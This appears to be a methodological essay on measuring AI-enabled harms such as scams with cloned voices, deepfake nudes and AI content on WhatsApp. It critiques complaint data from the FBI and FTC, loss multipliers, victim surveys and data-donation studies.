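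For now, the headline figure is better for the overall share of complaints, and the breakdown is better for the mix of crimes. Combining them gives inconsistent answers. For example, investment fraud is 71% of the headline AI losses but 79% of the losses in the breakdown. The gap between the totals also affects the shares by crime type in the table above. If the missing complaints have the same mix of crimes as the others, each share of complaints should be about a quarter higher, which would put investment fraud at 7.5% instead of 6%.

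### How the FTC adjusts for silence

The FTC's database, the Consumer Sentinel Network, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, up from 2.6 million the year before, with losses of $15.9 billion. Nearly 180 other organisations, including IC3, send reports to the database, so adding the FTC's $15.9 billion to the FBI's $20.9 billion would count some losses twice.

The FTC breaks down fraud reports by type of fraud, contact method and payment method, but not by whether AI was used, so the data can't show even roughly what share of fraud involves AI. The contact method data is more useful for identifying fraud that began in private channels. In 2025, people who named a contact method most often named text messages, but fraud that began on social media caused the largest losses, over $2 billion. The social media category does not separate public advertisements from direct messages.

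Most fraud victims never report to the FTC, and its staff publish a method for estimating unreported fraud. The method uses reporting rates from a study by Devesh Raval, an economist, which the FTC (2025) describes in a report on fraud against older adults. Raval took lists of affected customers from nine FTC cases against companies and checked how many of those customers had complained to the FTC or one of its partners. The reporting rate was 2.0% in cases with an average loss below $1,000 and 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. This method has an advantage over surveys because it doesn't depend on victims remembering a fraud or admitting to it. But its victims were all customers of companies that the FTC had sued, and no such customer list exists for an anonymous caller with a cloned voice.

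None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, although losses of that size make up 93% of the dollars in the database. The FTC therefore makes two estimates, which differ only in how they treat those large losses. Here is the calculation for 2024, with small differences from rounding:

| Size of loss | Reported | High estimate: reporting rate | High estimate: losses | Low estimate: reporting rate | Low estimate: losses |
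|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 2.0% | $7.7 billion | 2.0% | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 6.7% | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | $176 billion | 100% | $11.8 billion |
| Total | $12.8 billion | | $195.9 billion | | $31.3 billion |

The whole difference of about $165 billion comes from the assumed reporting rate for large losses, which has not been measured. A rate of 100% is surely too high, since some people who lose their savings tell nobody. A rate of 6.7% assumes that someone who lost $200,000 is no more likely to complain than someone who lost $1,500. If a quarter of the people with large losses reported them, the total would be about $67 billion.

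The FTC is open about this uncertainty, but others who use its figures tend to omit the low estimate. FTC officials told Congress in March 2026 that losses in 2024 "could be as high as" $195.9 billion. According to FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis*, a later report by the House Financial Services Committee said losses were likely "about $196 billion" once unreported cases are included. The committee thus treated the top of the FTC's range as the expected value. The range hasn't narrowed since. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, reports that the FTC's estimate for Americans aged 60 and over in 2025 runs from $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion.

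### One multiplier for every crime

*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, divides IC3's total losses by a reporting rate of 14%, which multiplies them by about 7.1. A July update applied the multiplier to 2025 and estimated losses of $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion in AI-enabled losses.

The 14% comes from a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of 51,200 adults, and is the share of fraud victims who reported to the police or other authorities. The survey is respectable, but using it this way creates two errors in opposite directions. A victim who tells the local police counts as having reported, but the complaint may never reach IC3, which makes the multiplier too small. The 14% is also a share of incidents, and the federation applies it to dollars. People with large losses probably report more often, which makes the multiplier too large.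 If victims reported 28% of the dollars, the total would be $75 billion.

The Consumer Federation of America states the second assumption but still calls its estimate conservative, partly because other studies found lower reporting rates. But it also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack contacted law enforcement, a rate that would lower the estimate to $80 billion. The $148.2 billion is best read as one scenario, and the federation hasn't shown that the true figure must be higher.

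The federation applies the same multiplier, 7.1, to every age group, state and type of crime. That can't be exactly right, because a company that lost $3 million to a fake invoice and a widower deceived by an online girlfriend have different reasons to report or keep quiet. A more basic problem for measuring AI harm is that a single multiplier leaves the AI-related share of losses unchanged, at 4.3%.

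IC3's AI figure is too low because some victims didn't report the fraud and some who did hadn't realised that AI was involved, for example in generating a voice. Dividing the figure by the reporting rate corrects only for the first problem, and it assumes that victims who didn't report would have mentioned AI as often as those who did.

If victims recognised AI in only a quarter of the dollars lost to AI-enabled fraud, the AI figure would rise from $6.3 billion to about $25 billion, using the federation's own multiplier. If a third of the dollars in complaints with the AI label came from scams that used AI only as bait, removing them would cut the $6.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Making both corrections would give about $17 billion. These rates are invented, but $6.3 billion is right only if the two errors cancel out.

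The press release also wrongly treats AI-enabled fraud as additional to the $148.2 billion, stating that it "added another $6.3 billion" (Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026)). The AI label marks complaints that are already in IC3's total, so the $6.3 billion is part of the $148.2 billion. The AI-related figure also overlaps heavily with the federation's separate figure for cryptocurrency, because 83% of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency.

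### What banks can see

Most scam victims who report the scam tell their bank, and only 13% of victims tell the FTC or federal law enforcement, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Survey finds most U.S. adults were scammed in 2025* (2026). Banks also know details that victims can get wrong, such as the exact amount, the time of the transfer and the receiving account. But they seldom know what persuaded the customer to pay, such as a phone call in which a mother thinks she hears her daughter scream.

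American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, when they suspect that a transaction involves crime. This generally applies to transactions of $5,000 or more, although banks can report smaller ones. People aged 60 and over reported a median loss of $900 to the FTC in 2024, so many scam payments fall below the threshold. FinCEN publishes counts by type of activity, but the reports are confidential by law, so outsiders can't read the descriptions that bank staff write.

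In November 2024 FinCEN asked banks to include the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in any report about a suspected deepfake, which should make these reports easy to find. It made a similar request in February 2023 for reports on cheque fraud linked to mail theft, and then counted 15,417 reports in six months, covering more than $688 million in transactions. That sum included attempts, so it doesn't measure losses.

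The deepfake tag is narrower than its name suggests, because FinCEN's alert concerned schemes that target financial institutions. The alert's main examples were AI-made identity documents, photographs and videos that criminals used to pass a bank's checks and open accounts. Bank staff can examine these fakes and sometimes detect them. They don't have a recording of a scam call to a customer, so they can tag that case only if the customer suspects a cloned voice and says so. A rise in tagged reports would therefore be better evidence about attacks on banks than about cloned voices in family emergency scams.

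British banks keep a consistent record of where payment scams begin, which American complaint data lack. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, publishes figures on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks customers into sending the money themselves. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2025* puts losses in 2024 at £450.7 million. About 70% of cases began online, but they accounted for only 29% of the losses. Another 16% began with calls or texts and accounted for 36% of the losses. The average scam by phone or text therefore cost about five times as much as the average online one.

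This is evidence that counting cases can understate the role of private channels. It doesn't show how many of the callers used AI, and "online" includes private chats as well as public advertisements, so it can cover both a fake investment video on Facebook and a romance scam that moved from a dating site to WhatsApp.

Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre combines complaints to a consumer site and a police site with data from banks and other bodies. It reported total losses of A$2.03 billion in 2024, down about 26% from A$2.74 billion in 2023. Over the same period, losses reported to IC3 rose by 33%. Australian banks and phone companies may have become better at blocking scams, or criminals may have turned to other countries. The fall is a reason not to assume that better AI tools increase fraud losses everywhere, but AI may still have had an effect, since Australia's losses might have fallen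 further without it.

American data remain more scattered. GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), testimony from the audit office of Congress, identifies at least 13 federal agencies that work against scams, each largely on its own. Companies have trouble sharing data too. The FTC describes a project on scam texts in which banks and phone companies couldn't agree on what data, if any, they could share about messages that impersonate banks. To work out how much money a fake text earned, an analyst needs both the phone company's record of the text and the bank's record of the payment.

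### What each series can support

| Series | Trend | Floor for AI-enabled harm | Size of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3, all complaints | Reported online crime, if the form and sorting stay the same | No | Good for people who complain |
| IC3, AI label | None yet, since 2025 is the first year | Nearly, once someone removes bait cases and false suspicions | Good for the complaints that carry it |
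| FTC reports | Reported fraud, by contact method | No, since there is no AI heading | Good for people who complain |
| FTC adjusted range | Weak, because the rates stay fixed while real reporting may change | No | A very wide range |
| Consumer Federation estimate | Repeats IC3's trend | No | One scenario |
| Tagged suspicious activity reports | Poor at first, while banks learn to use the tag | For deepfakes aimed at banks, after checking | Transactions, including attempts |
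| UK Finance | Good for payment scams, if refund rules stay the same | No | Good for cases that banks know about |
| Australian combined data | Better than any one of its sources | No | Reported losses |

None of these series can measure the harm that would not have happened without AI, because even a complaint correctly labelled as involving AI might describe a scam that would have worked just as well with a human voice.

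### When the form changes

A change in how people report fraud can look like a change in fraud itself. The FTC cites a study by Raval and another economist of a redesign that made the agency's reporting website easier to use. Reports rose substantially, and older adults' reports rose the most. Someone who saw only the annual totals could have concluded that scammers were targeting older adults more.

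Complaint figures can also change because different people complain. In 2024 the number of fraud reports to the FTC was stable, but reported losses rose by 25%. According to the FTC, the share of people reporting a fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Scammers may have become more successful, or people who spotted a scam without losing money may have become less likely to report it. The second explanation would raise the share without more victims, but it wouldn't explain the higher total losses.

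Phishing and spoofing complaints to IC3 from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Scam texts may well have become more common, but a seventeenfold increase in two years for such a long-established crime suggests that IC3 also changed how it collected or sorted complaints. The FBI does not explain the increase.

Refund rules also affect fraud counts. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. This raises the count by giving customers a reason to report losses they might once have written off in embarrassment, such as a £300 loan. It also lowers the count by giving banks a reason to check whether each case meets the definition of fraud. A comparison of 2023 with 2025 could therefore overstate or understate the change in fraud.

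This problem will affect IC3's AI label from its second year. Suppose that victims recognised AI in 25% of AI-enabled frauds in 2025 and that, after a year of news stories about cloned voices, they recognise it in 40%. With no change in crime or reporting, AI complaints would rise by 60%, from 22,364 to about 35,800. Some of the additional complaints would come from people who were right about the AI, but others might come from people who mistook a human voice for AI.

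Comparing the AI count with all complaints of the same crime type can help explain a rise in AI complaints. If AI complaints about investment fraud rise by 60% while investment complaints as a whole stay flat, the cause probably isn't a surge in fraud. Scammers may have switched to AI, or victims may have become quicker to suspect it, and the complaint totals can't show which. A sudden jump in the month of a Senate hearing or a new question on the complaint form would suggest that victims had become quicker to suspect AI, because scammers have no reason to change their methods at that time.

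## Surveys that ask people whether they were harmed

A victim survey asks a sample of the whole population about the harm, whether or not they told anyone at the time, while complaint figures cover only people who chose to complain. A survey can therefore count a widow who never phoned the police about a fake grandson. It avoids two of the four filters between an event and a dataset, reporting and recording. The other two remain, since a man who still believes his online girlfriend is real will answer that nobody has cheated him, and a mother who took a cloned voice for her daughter's can't say that the caller used AI. Surveys also add errors of their own, because people forget, exaggerate and misread questions.

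### How Gallup arrived at $68 billion

The main recent survey of American scam victims is *United States of Scams* (2026), which Gallup produced with the Stop Scams Alliance, an industry-backed group. Between January 8 and February 18, 2026, 5,173 adults answered online or by post. They belong to a probability panel, which Gallup recruited at random, mostly by dialling random phone numbers.

Gallup defined a scam as deceiving someone into losing money, and told people to leave out identity theft and card fraud unless the thief had personally tricked them. In the sample, 10% said that a scammer had deceived them or someone in their household in 2025, and 5.8% said that they were the victim themselves. The dollar estimate uses only those personal victims:

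**5.8% × 267,241,508 adults × $4,371 average loss = $67.8 billion**

The average is the weak part. Gallup's 95% confidence interval for it, which allows for the luck of who ended up in the sample, runs from $2,055 to $7,725. The published interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. (Multiplying the two ends by 15.5 million victims gives $32 billion and $120 billion, so Gallup must have calculated the total's interval slightly differently.)

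Gallup describes the loss as "at least $68 billion" because it asked only about each household's most costly scam and left out children and forgotten cases. Those are good reasons to think the method misses some losses, but the true total could still be well under $68 billion, since the interval extends down to less than half of that. The figure also includes money that victims later got back, although in 66% of cases the victim recovered nothing.

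### A few large losses

Malek Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, reports a survey in which 56% of the scams cost $500 or less. The average loss was $5,578 across all the scams that people described, including those against other members of their household. The scams that cost $500 or less would account for only 5% of the money even if each had cost the full $500.

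The published figures allow a rough estimate of how concentrated the remaining losses are. The middle half of the losses ran from $125 to $2,000, with a median of $500, so each quartile is four times the one before. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, has this pattern. Fitted to the three quartiles, it has a standard deviation of about 2.06 for the logarithms and an average loss of about $4,100, which is reasonably close to the actual average. In that distribution, the top 5% of victims account for about two-thirds of the money lost. Gallup had about 300 personal victims, so the answers of roughly 15 people would account for most of a national estimate.

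Each respondent represents about 51,700 adults, so a reported loss of $500 adds $26 million to the total, and a reported loss of $200,000 adds $10.3 billion. Without the person who reported losing $200,000, the estimate would have been 15% lower.

Rare, very large losses can make a survey's estimate much too low or much too high. If one adult in 20,000 loses $500,000 in a year, the true total is $6.7 billion. A survey of 5,173 people has a 77% chance of including none of these adults and missing the whole sum. If it includes one, that person adds $26 billion to the estimate. A survey can therefore easily come out too low, even though the surprising results that people remember tend to be the high ones. Halving the width of Gallup's interval would take about four times as many respondents, or more than 20,000.

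In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) made the classic case against using surveys to estimate total losses. When losses are very uneven, wrong answers don't cancel out, because nobody can report losing less than zero but there is no limit on how much a person can overstate. The title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many partners of the opposite sex as women do, which is impossible in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. Most of the gap comes from a small number of men who give very large figures. In a 2006 FTC identity theft survey of 4,917 people, analysts threw out two answers they judged not credible. Those two answers would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the estimated total.

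Florêncio and Herley recommend dividing the average loss by the median. They take a ratio much above four as a sign that a survey would need an impractically large sample, and they would discard any survey that doesn't publish both numbers. Gallup published both, and its ratio is 11. Its interval also accounts only for sampling error, so an invented $200,000 loss would be counted as real. The $68 billion estimate shows that losses are probably in the tens of billions, but it is a poor basis for saying that they rose or fell by a fifth from one year to the next.

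### Public bait, private conversation

Percentages of victims are much more stable than dollar totals, because each victim counts once however much they lost. Gallup asked victims where the scam began and where most of the contact took place. About 17% of scams began with a purchase on a website, 15% with a phone call, 12% with a post on social media and 10% with a text message. So at least 29% began somewhere outsiders could have looked, on a website or social media. But the most common main methods of contact were phone calls (21%), texts (19%), email (17%) and direct messages (16%), which are all private and add up to 73%.

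Half of the scams used two or more methods of contact, but Gallup did not publish how many started in public and moved to a private conversation. The interviews include examples of this. A woman in her 20s found a freelance job advertised on LinkedIn. The supposed employer replied by email, asked her to switch to texts, and then interviewed her in writing on Microsoft Teams. A man in his 20s asked about an item on Facebook Marketplace, and the seller told him it was gone and sent him a link to another shop.

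In cases like these, a researcher who collects public posts can find the post that attracts the victim but not the deception or payment that follows, and a fake job advertisement may look just like a real one. Phone companies and messaging services have the opposite problem, because they can see the chat but not the post that convinced the victim to join it. Dividing harms into public and private therefore works much less well for whole scams than for channels, and adding a count of fake advertisements to a count of fraudulent chats will count some scams twice.

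The answers on reporting explain why complaint data are so incomplete. Victims or their households told at least one organisation in 79% of cases. They told a bank or other financial institution in 55%, a payment app in 25%, state or local police in 18%, and the FTC or federal law enforcement in 13%. Among people who reported to nobody, 75% thought reporting wouldn't help them get the money back, and 58% weren't sure where to go.

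Larger losses are more likely to reach the federal government:

| Loss | Reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement |
|---|---|
| Under $125 | 3% |
| $125 to $1,999 | 11% |
| $2,000 or more | 20% |

That 20% is much closer to the 6.7% that the FTC assumes for large losses in its high estimate than to the 100% in its low estimate. But it is based on roughly two dozen people, and its top group combines losses of $2,500 with losses of $250,000.

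### The 12% who mentioned AI

Gallup gave victims a list of features and asked which ones the scam had included. Of the 472 people who described a scam, 12% (about 57 people) ticked "AI or a deepfake". The report gives a margin of error of ±5.2 points for this group, which applies to percentages near 50. For 12%, the margin is about ±3.4 points, giving a range of roughly 9% to 15%. If the same share applied to Gallup's estimated 15.1 million personal victims, scams against about 1.8 million Americans would have involved AI in one year.

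This is more than five times the share of complaints to the FBI that mention AI (2.2%). Much of the gap is probably because Gallup's question mentioned AI, whereas people filling in the FBI's form have to think to mention it themselves. A prompt helps people remember a video that looked odd, but it can also lead them to guess. As with the FBI's label, a yes can also mean that the scammer used AI only as bait.

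Gallup left respondents to judge for themselves whether the scammer used AI, so the 12% could be too low or too high. Call the true share of AI-enabled scams *s*, the share of their victims who recognise the AI *r*, and the share of other victims who wrongly suspect it *f*. Then 12% = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*, which gives *s* = (12% − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*). The rates below are invented:

| Victims of AI scams who recognise the AI | Victims of other scams who suspect AI | True share that would produce 12% |
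|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 12% |
| 40% | 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 5% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 7% |

Changing the rate of false suspicion by five percentage points moves the estimate from 20% to 7%, so false suspicion matters at least as much as missed clones. It seems to be less common in real life than in the laboratory, where Barrington and colleagues' listeners mistook about a third of human voices for AI. Phone calls were involved in 45% of the scams in Gallup's survey, so at that error rate, suspicions about voices alone would have put the share of scams with suspected AI at 15% or more. How many clones victims miss remains unknown, and people's confidence doesn't show how well they detect them. In a survey by AARP, the American association for people over 50, 64% of adults were confident that they could spot AI-driven scams.

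### Six per cent or a third of the country

Other surveys of Americans give totals that look incompatible with Gallup's. *A Pervasive Threat* (Bera, 2025), an analysis for the Aspen Institute think tank, reports that 33% of adults, or 87.5 million people, experienced a fraud or scam in a single year. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* reports that 38% of all adults have lost money to fraud. The share who have lost money is 17% in both the *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), from the consumer testing organisation Consumer Reports, and AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC.

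| Survey | Adults asked | What counts as a yes | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 5,173 | A scammer deceived the person into losing money | 2025 | 6% |
| Gallup | 5,173 | The same | Adult life | 24% |
| AP-NORC | 1,133 | A scammer got the person to give away money | Ever | 17% |
| Consumer Reports | 4,682 | The person lost money to a cyberattack or digital scam, even if refunded | Ever | 17% |
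| AARP | 1,696 | Someone stole money through fraud, or misused sensitive information | Ever | 38% |
| Bera | 3,812 | Someone took or tried to take money | Past 12 months | 33% |

All five groups used probability panels, so the type of sample explains little of the spread in their results. The recall period explains a lot of it. Gallup's figure rises from 6% for one year to 24% for a lifetime. AARP's 38% covers decades, so it isn't comparable to Gallup's 6%.

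Bera's 33% covers only a year, so the wording must explain the figure. It covers situations in which someone "takes or tries to take your money, without your permission or through deception", including a scam text that the recipient deleted and charges on a stolen card number that the bank refunded. Bera states this in the notes and recommends that future surveys separate fraud from scams.

Bera also reports $42.7 billion in unrefunded losses, with an average of nearly $2,400. Dividing the total by the average gives about 18 million people, or 7% of adults. The same survey is the source of the claim that a third of the country experienced a scam, but this loss rate is very close to Gallup's 6%, even though Bera's total also includes card fraud. The $42.7 billion is lower than Gallup's $68 billion partly because it leaves out refunded losses, and it is well within Gallup's interval.

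Wording also affects where victims say they reported. In Bera's survey, about 77% of victims told their financial institution or the company involved, while 55% of those in Gallup's told a bank. People whose card a thief has used have to contact the bank to get a refund, but someone who willingly sent $300 to a fake landlord may see no point in doing so.

Two Consumer Reports surveys come close to an experiment on question wording. The *2024 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* asked one general question about whether people had ever encountered a cyberattack or digital scam, and 46% said yes. The 2026 survey offered a checklist that included spam from strangers, fake invoices and counterfeit goods, and 91% ticked at least one item. Nearly half of adults can't have encountered their first digital scam in those two years, so the checklist must have reminded people of things they hadn't thought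 to mention.

The share who had ever lost money also rose, from 9% in 2024 to 17%. Consumer Reports' *2025 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2025) had put it at about one in ten. New victims could explain some of the increase, since Gallup found that 6% had lost money in a single year, but many of those people had also lost money before, so they would not add to the share. Most of the increase probably comes from the checklist too.

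AARP's surveys show ordinary sampling noise. AARP (2025) found that 41% of 1,423 adults had experienced fraud, compared with 38% a year later. The share of people who have ever experienced fraud shouldn't drop three points in a year, and the difference is within the margin of error for samples of this size. A three-point change in either direction between these surveys wouldn't be good evidence that fraud was rising or falling.

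Companies often publish less about the questions in their surveys. F-Secure sells protection against scams, and its *Scam losses double as fraud reaches more than half of all consumers* (2026) reports nearly 40 million American victims in a year, more than twice Gallup's estimate. Credit One Bank's *AI financial scams have already reached 2 out of 5 US consumers* (2026) reports that 40% have "faced" such a scam. That could include both people who lost their savings and people who scrolled past a fake celebrity advertisement, so the 40% can't be converted into a number of victims.

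### When one false yes in 200 is too many

A few people will wrongly answer yes to almost any survey question because they misread it, remember a scam from three years ago as last year's, want to be helpful, or make things up. These false answers hardly affect the results for common experiences, but they can account for most of the yes answers about rare ones.

Suppose that 0.5% of people who did not suffer a harm say that they did, and that every real victim answers correctly:

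| True rate | Rate the survey finds | Share of yes answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.4% | 2% |
| 5.8% | 6.3% | 8% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 83% |

The last row could describe payments to callers with cloned voices. If one American adult in 1,000 made such a payment in a year, a survey the size of Gallup's would contain about five real victims and 26 people who answered yes by mistake. The researchers would report about six times the true number of victims. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because both groups would grow in proportion.

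False answers of no can't offset this. In the last row, 999 people could give a false yes for every one who could give a false no. If half of the real victims in that row kept quiet from shame, the result would fall only from 0.6% to 0.55%. Florêncio and Herley make the same argument with an example in which 1% of people are harmed and 1% are habitual liars, so up to half of the reports could be invented.

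Surveys can also be skewed by who responds. For a rare harm, the rate a survey finds is roughly the true rate multiplied by the ratio of the victims' response rate to everyone else's. If victims of a scam were twice as likely as others to complete a questionnaire about scams, Gallup's 5.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 3%. If shame made them half as likely, the true rate would be about 11%. Weighting by age, race and education doesn't fix this, because victims and non-victims who match on all three can still respond at different rates. A standing panel reduces the problem, since its members joined before they were told the subject.

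Gallup's 12% for AI is partly protected from casual false answers because respondents had to say that someone in the household was the victim of a scam, say who, and give an amount above zero before they could tick AI. A single question put to the whole sample, such as "Did anyone use AI to scam you last year?", would lack these checks. In Gallup's data, only about 0.7% of adults lost money to a scam they thought involved AI, so even one false yes in every 200 answers could seriously inflate the estimate.

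A survey about a rare AI harm needs follow-up questions on the date, the amount lost and how the contact happened, and preferably a check of some answers against bank records or messages. Without those, the result is closer to an upper bound than a lower bound, unless the researchers have reason to think that many victims are hiding the harm or don't know it happened.

### Who pays for the surveys

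Gallup's funders include JPMorganChase, the American Bankers Association Foundation, AT&T, Meta, the dating company Match Group, and Feedzai and Netcraft, which sell anti-fraud tools. Their interests conflict, because security firms gain customers when scams look common, while platforms and phone companies have reason to dislike a finding that scams start on their services. Gallup states that the findings are its own, and it published its questions, calculation and interval, so readers can easily criticise the loss figure.

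JPMorganChase, the payment service Zelle, Target, Amazon and others supported Bera's analysis, and the Stop Scams Alliance and AARP were partners in it. The survey data came from the University of Southern California. AARP's partnership makes the two projects less separate than they look, although different teams asked the questions. AARP and Consumer Reports both campaign for stronger consumer protection, and AARP runs a fraud helpline. AARP's article reports that 38% have "lost money to fraud", but leaves out the part of its definition that covers misused information.

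The pressure probably affects which number goes in the headline, and a reader can correct for that by checking the question wording. None of this is evidence that anyone altered the data.

### Sexual deepfakes

Surveys matter most for harms that victims almost never report. A UNICEF study of 21 countries estimated that 20 million children aged 12 to 17, almost one in five, experienced sexual exploitation or abuse involving technology in a single year. The authorities received reports of less than 1% of those experiences, according to allAfrica's *1 in 5 Children Across 21 Countries Have Experienced Tech-Facilitated Sexual Exploitation* (2026). The study covers every kind of technology, so it can't be used to estimate what AI contributed.

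Researchers have measured sexual deepfakes much less. The review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* calls research on how common they are "scant" and finds that studies often merge them with other abuse of intimate images. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey in several countries, notes that most earlier work focuses on people who share real images.

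The most recent American figures for how many teenagers have had a deepfake nude made of them differ by a factor of nine. Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveys 1,000 people aged 9 to 17 every year (Thorn, 2026). In the 2025 round, 4% of teenagers said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, according to Thorn's *As AI Becomes Part of Kids' Response to Online Harm*. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports a figure of 36.3% among 557 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 55.3% of whom said that they had made at least one image with a "nudification" tool.

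Sampling error can't explain the gap between Thorn's 4% and Steel's 36%, since Steel's margin is about ±4 points. A normal number of careless answers can't explain it either, since a third of unaffected teenagers would have to give a false yes to raise 4% to 36%. Careless answers could still distort Thorn's figure, because if 1% of unaffected teenagers said yes by mistake or as a joke, about a quarter of the 4% would be false. The questions or the samples must differ in some important way. Steel asked about sexualised images made with general content-creation software as well as nudification tools, so its figure may include much milder pictures than deepfake nudes.

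Thorn's earlier survey, *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), makes 36% hard to believe as the national share of teenagers who are victims of fake nudes. In that survey, 6% of teenagers said they were victims, and 10% said they personally knew one. If 36% of teenagers were victims, someone who knew just five others well would have only about a 10% chance of not knowing a victim, yet 90% of the teenagers surveyed didn't report knowing one. This is a rough check that can't rule out 36%, because victims keep quiet and the tools spread between the two surveys.

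European figures fall in between. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* cites a survey in which 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" nude deepfakes, which could include receiving one as well as appearing in one. It also cites Spanish research in which one in five young people said that someone had used AI to make naked images of them before they turned 18. Few of them called it abuse, so a question about "abuse" would have missed most of them.

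All of these surveys miss people who don't know they were harmed. A girl who never learns that a deepfake of her exists will truthfully answer no. Fraud surveys have this problem to a lesser degree, because a person who loses $500 usually finds out eventually. Researchers studying deepfakes can partly get around it by asking teenagers what they have seen or made. When Thorn asked, 7% of teenagers said they had seen a deepfake nude of another young person, and another 13% weren't sure because they couldn't tell if the picture was real.

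## Looking directly at messages, texts and calls

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to tell a stranger. Researchers can avoid both problems by reading the messages, but they can't intercept private channels, and end-to-end encryption often prevents even the operator from reading what users send. They need someone who already has the content, such as a WhatsApp user who hands over a chat, a phone customer who reports a text, or the owner of a dummy phone number who records its calls. Their results depend heavily on who provides the content.

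### How much sharing happens out of sight

For several years Meta offered a tool called CrowdTangle that gave a rough idea of how much Facebook activity public data missed. For any web link, it showed the number of interactions (likes, comments and shares) on the public posts it tracked, and the total for all Facebook posts, including those that only friends or group members could see. Garimella, in *Private Sharing of Public Content on Facebook*, compared the two counts. (Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University, also led or joined most of the WhatsApp studies below.)

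*Beyond the Public Feed*, an online presentation of the study, gives the example of a YouTube video that spread election misinformation. The public count showed about 2,800 interactions with it on Facebook, but there were about 109,000 more that researchers could not see.

The gap varied greatly between sources. For about 72% of links to the New York Times, public posts made up a fifth of the activity or less. Links to the right-wing sites Breitbart and Newsmax were much more public. An analyst who relied on public posts would miss more of the sharing of mainstream news than of partisan news, which doesn't fit the assumption that people keep the worst material private. Among news stories about COVID-19, however, those on vaccines and conspiracy theories were more private than those on sport. A story about a conspiracy theory may promote it or debunk it, so this doesn't settle how people share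 falsehoods.

Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson (2023), in *Understanding Differences in News Article Interaction Patterns on Facebook*, made a similar comparison for 19,050 news articles that human raters had scored for reliability. Of 225.3 million interactions, 70.4 million (31%) were on public posts. Articles in the "reliable" class had a smaller private share of interactions than both the most reliable articles and the unreliable ones, so the private share didn't rise steadily as reliability fell.

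Both studies calculated the private part by subtracting public counts from totals, which makes it too large. CrowdTangle tracked pages, public groups and verified profiles, so a post that an ordinary user made visible to everyone would usually count as private. No single multiplier turns public counts into totals. The 31% figure implies multiplying by 3.2, but the YouTube video needed a multiplier of about 40. The newest articles in Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson's data also date from before ChatGPT's release, and a link to a news story is very different from a message a scammer writes to one person.

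### What WhatsApp users in India handed over

Data donation is a more direct method, in which people consent to let researchers study messages or logs on their devices. Garimella and the political scientist Simon Chauchard built a donation tool for WhatsApp that removes names and phone numbers and blurs faces. It also picks out messages that WhatsApp labels "forwarded many times", meaning they are at least five forwards away from the original sender.

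For *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella used data donated by about 400 people in Indian villages, covering more than 1,000 groups and a million pieces of content. From August to October 2023, just over 2,000 items carried the "forwarded many times" label. Garimella checked them by hand and found that fewer than a dozen, or less than 0.6%, were made with generative AI. The AI-generated items included pictures of a futuristic railway station, passed off as a new one in Ayodhya, and a video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. During the 2024 general election, Garimella gave a similar estimate in BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*: "Maybe 1% of the content we have seen is AI-generated."

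This result is evidence against the idea that private channels must hide a large AI problem. WhatsApp has more than 500 million users in India, nobody moderates its encrypted groups, and the ruling party has spent years building networks to spread content through them. If AI deception were common wherever outsiders couldn't look, it should have been common in these groups. Missed cases are unlikely to reverse the result. Even if Garimella recognised only one AI item in five, the true share would still be about 3%.

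False content was common. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, report that a professional fact-checker examined 2,019 viral items from the last three months of 2023 and classed 401, about 20%, as misinformation. People evidently made most of it without AI, as the comparison with cheap fakes would predict.

Researchers have since used the method in other countries and on much larger samples. *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) uses small samples from India, Indonesia and Colombia. *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* (Nemani and Garimella) uses a much larger round of Indian data that covers the 2024 election. Neither study focuses on AI, so Garimella's count from 2023 remains the most useful for AI content.

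| Study | Place and period | Donors | Groups | Main result for viral messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella | India, Aug–Oct 2023 | about 400 | over 1,000 | Fewer than 12 of 2,000+ made with AI |
| Garimella and colleagues | India, June–Aug 2023 | 31 | 164 | Over 25% misinformation |
| Garimella and colleagues | Indonesia, Mar–July 2024 | 74 | 97 | 30% misinformation |
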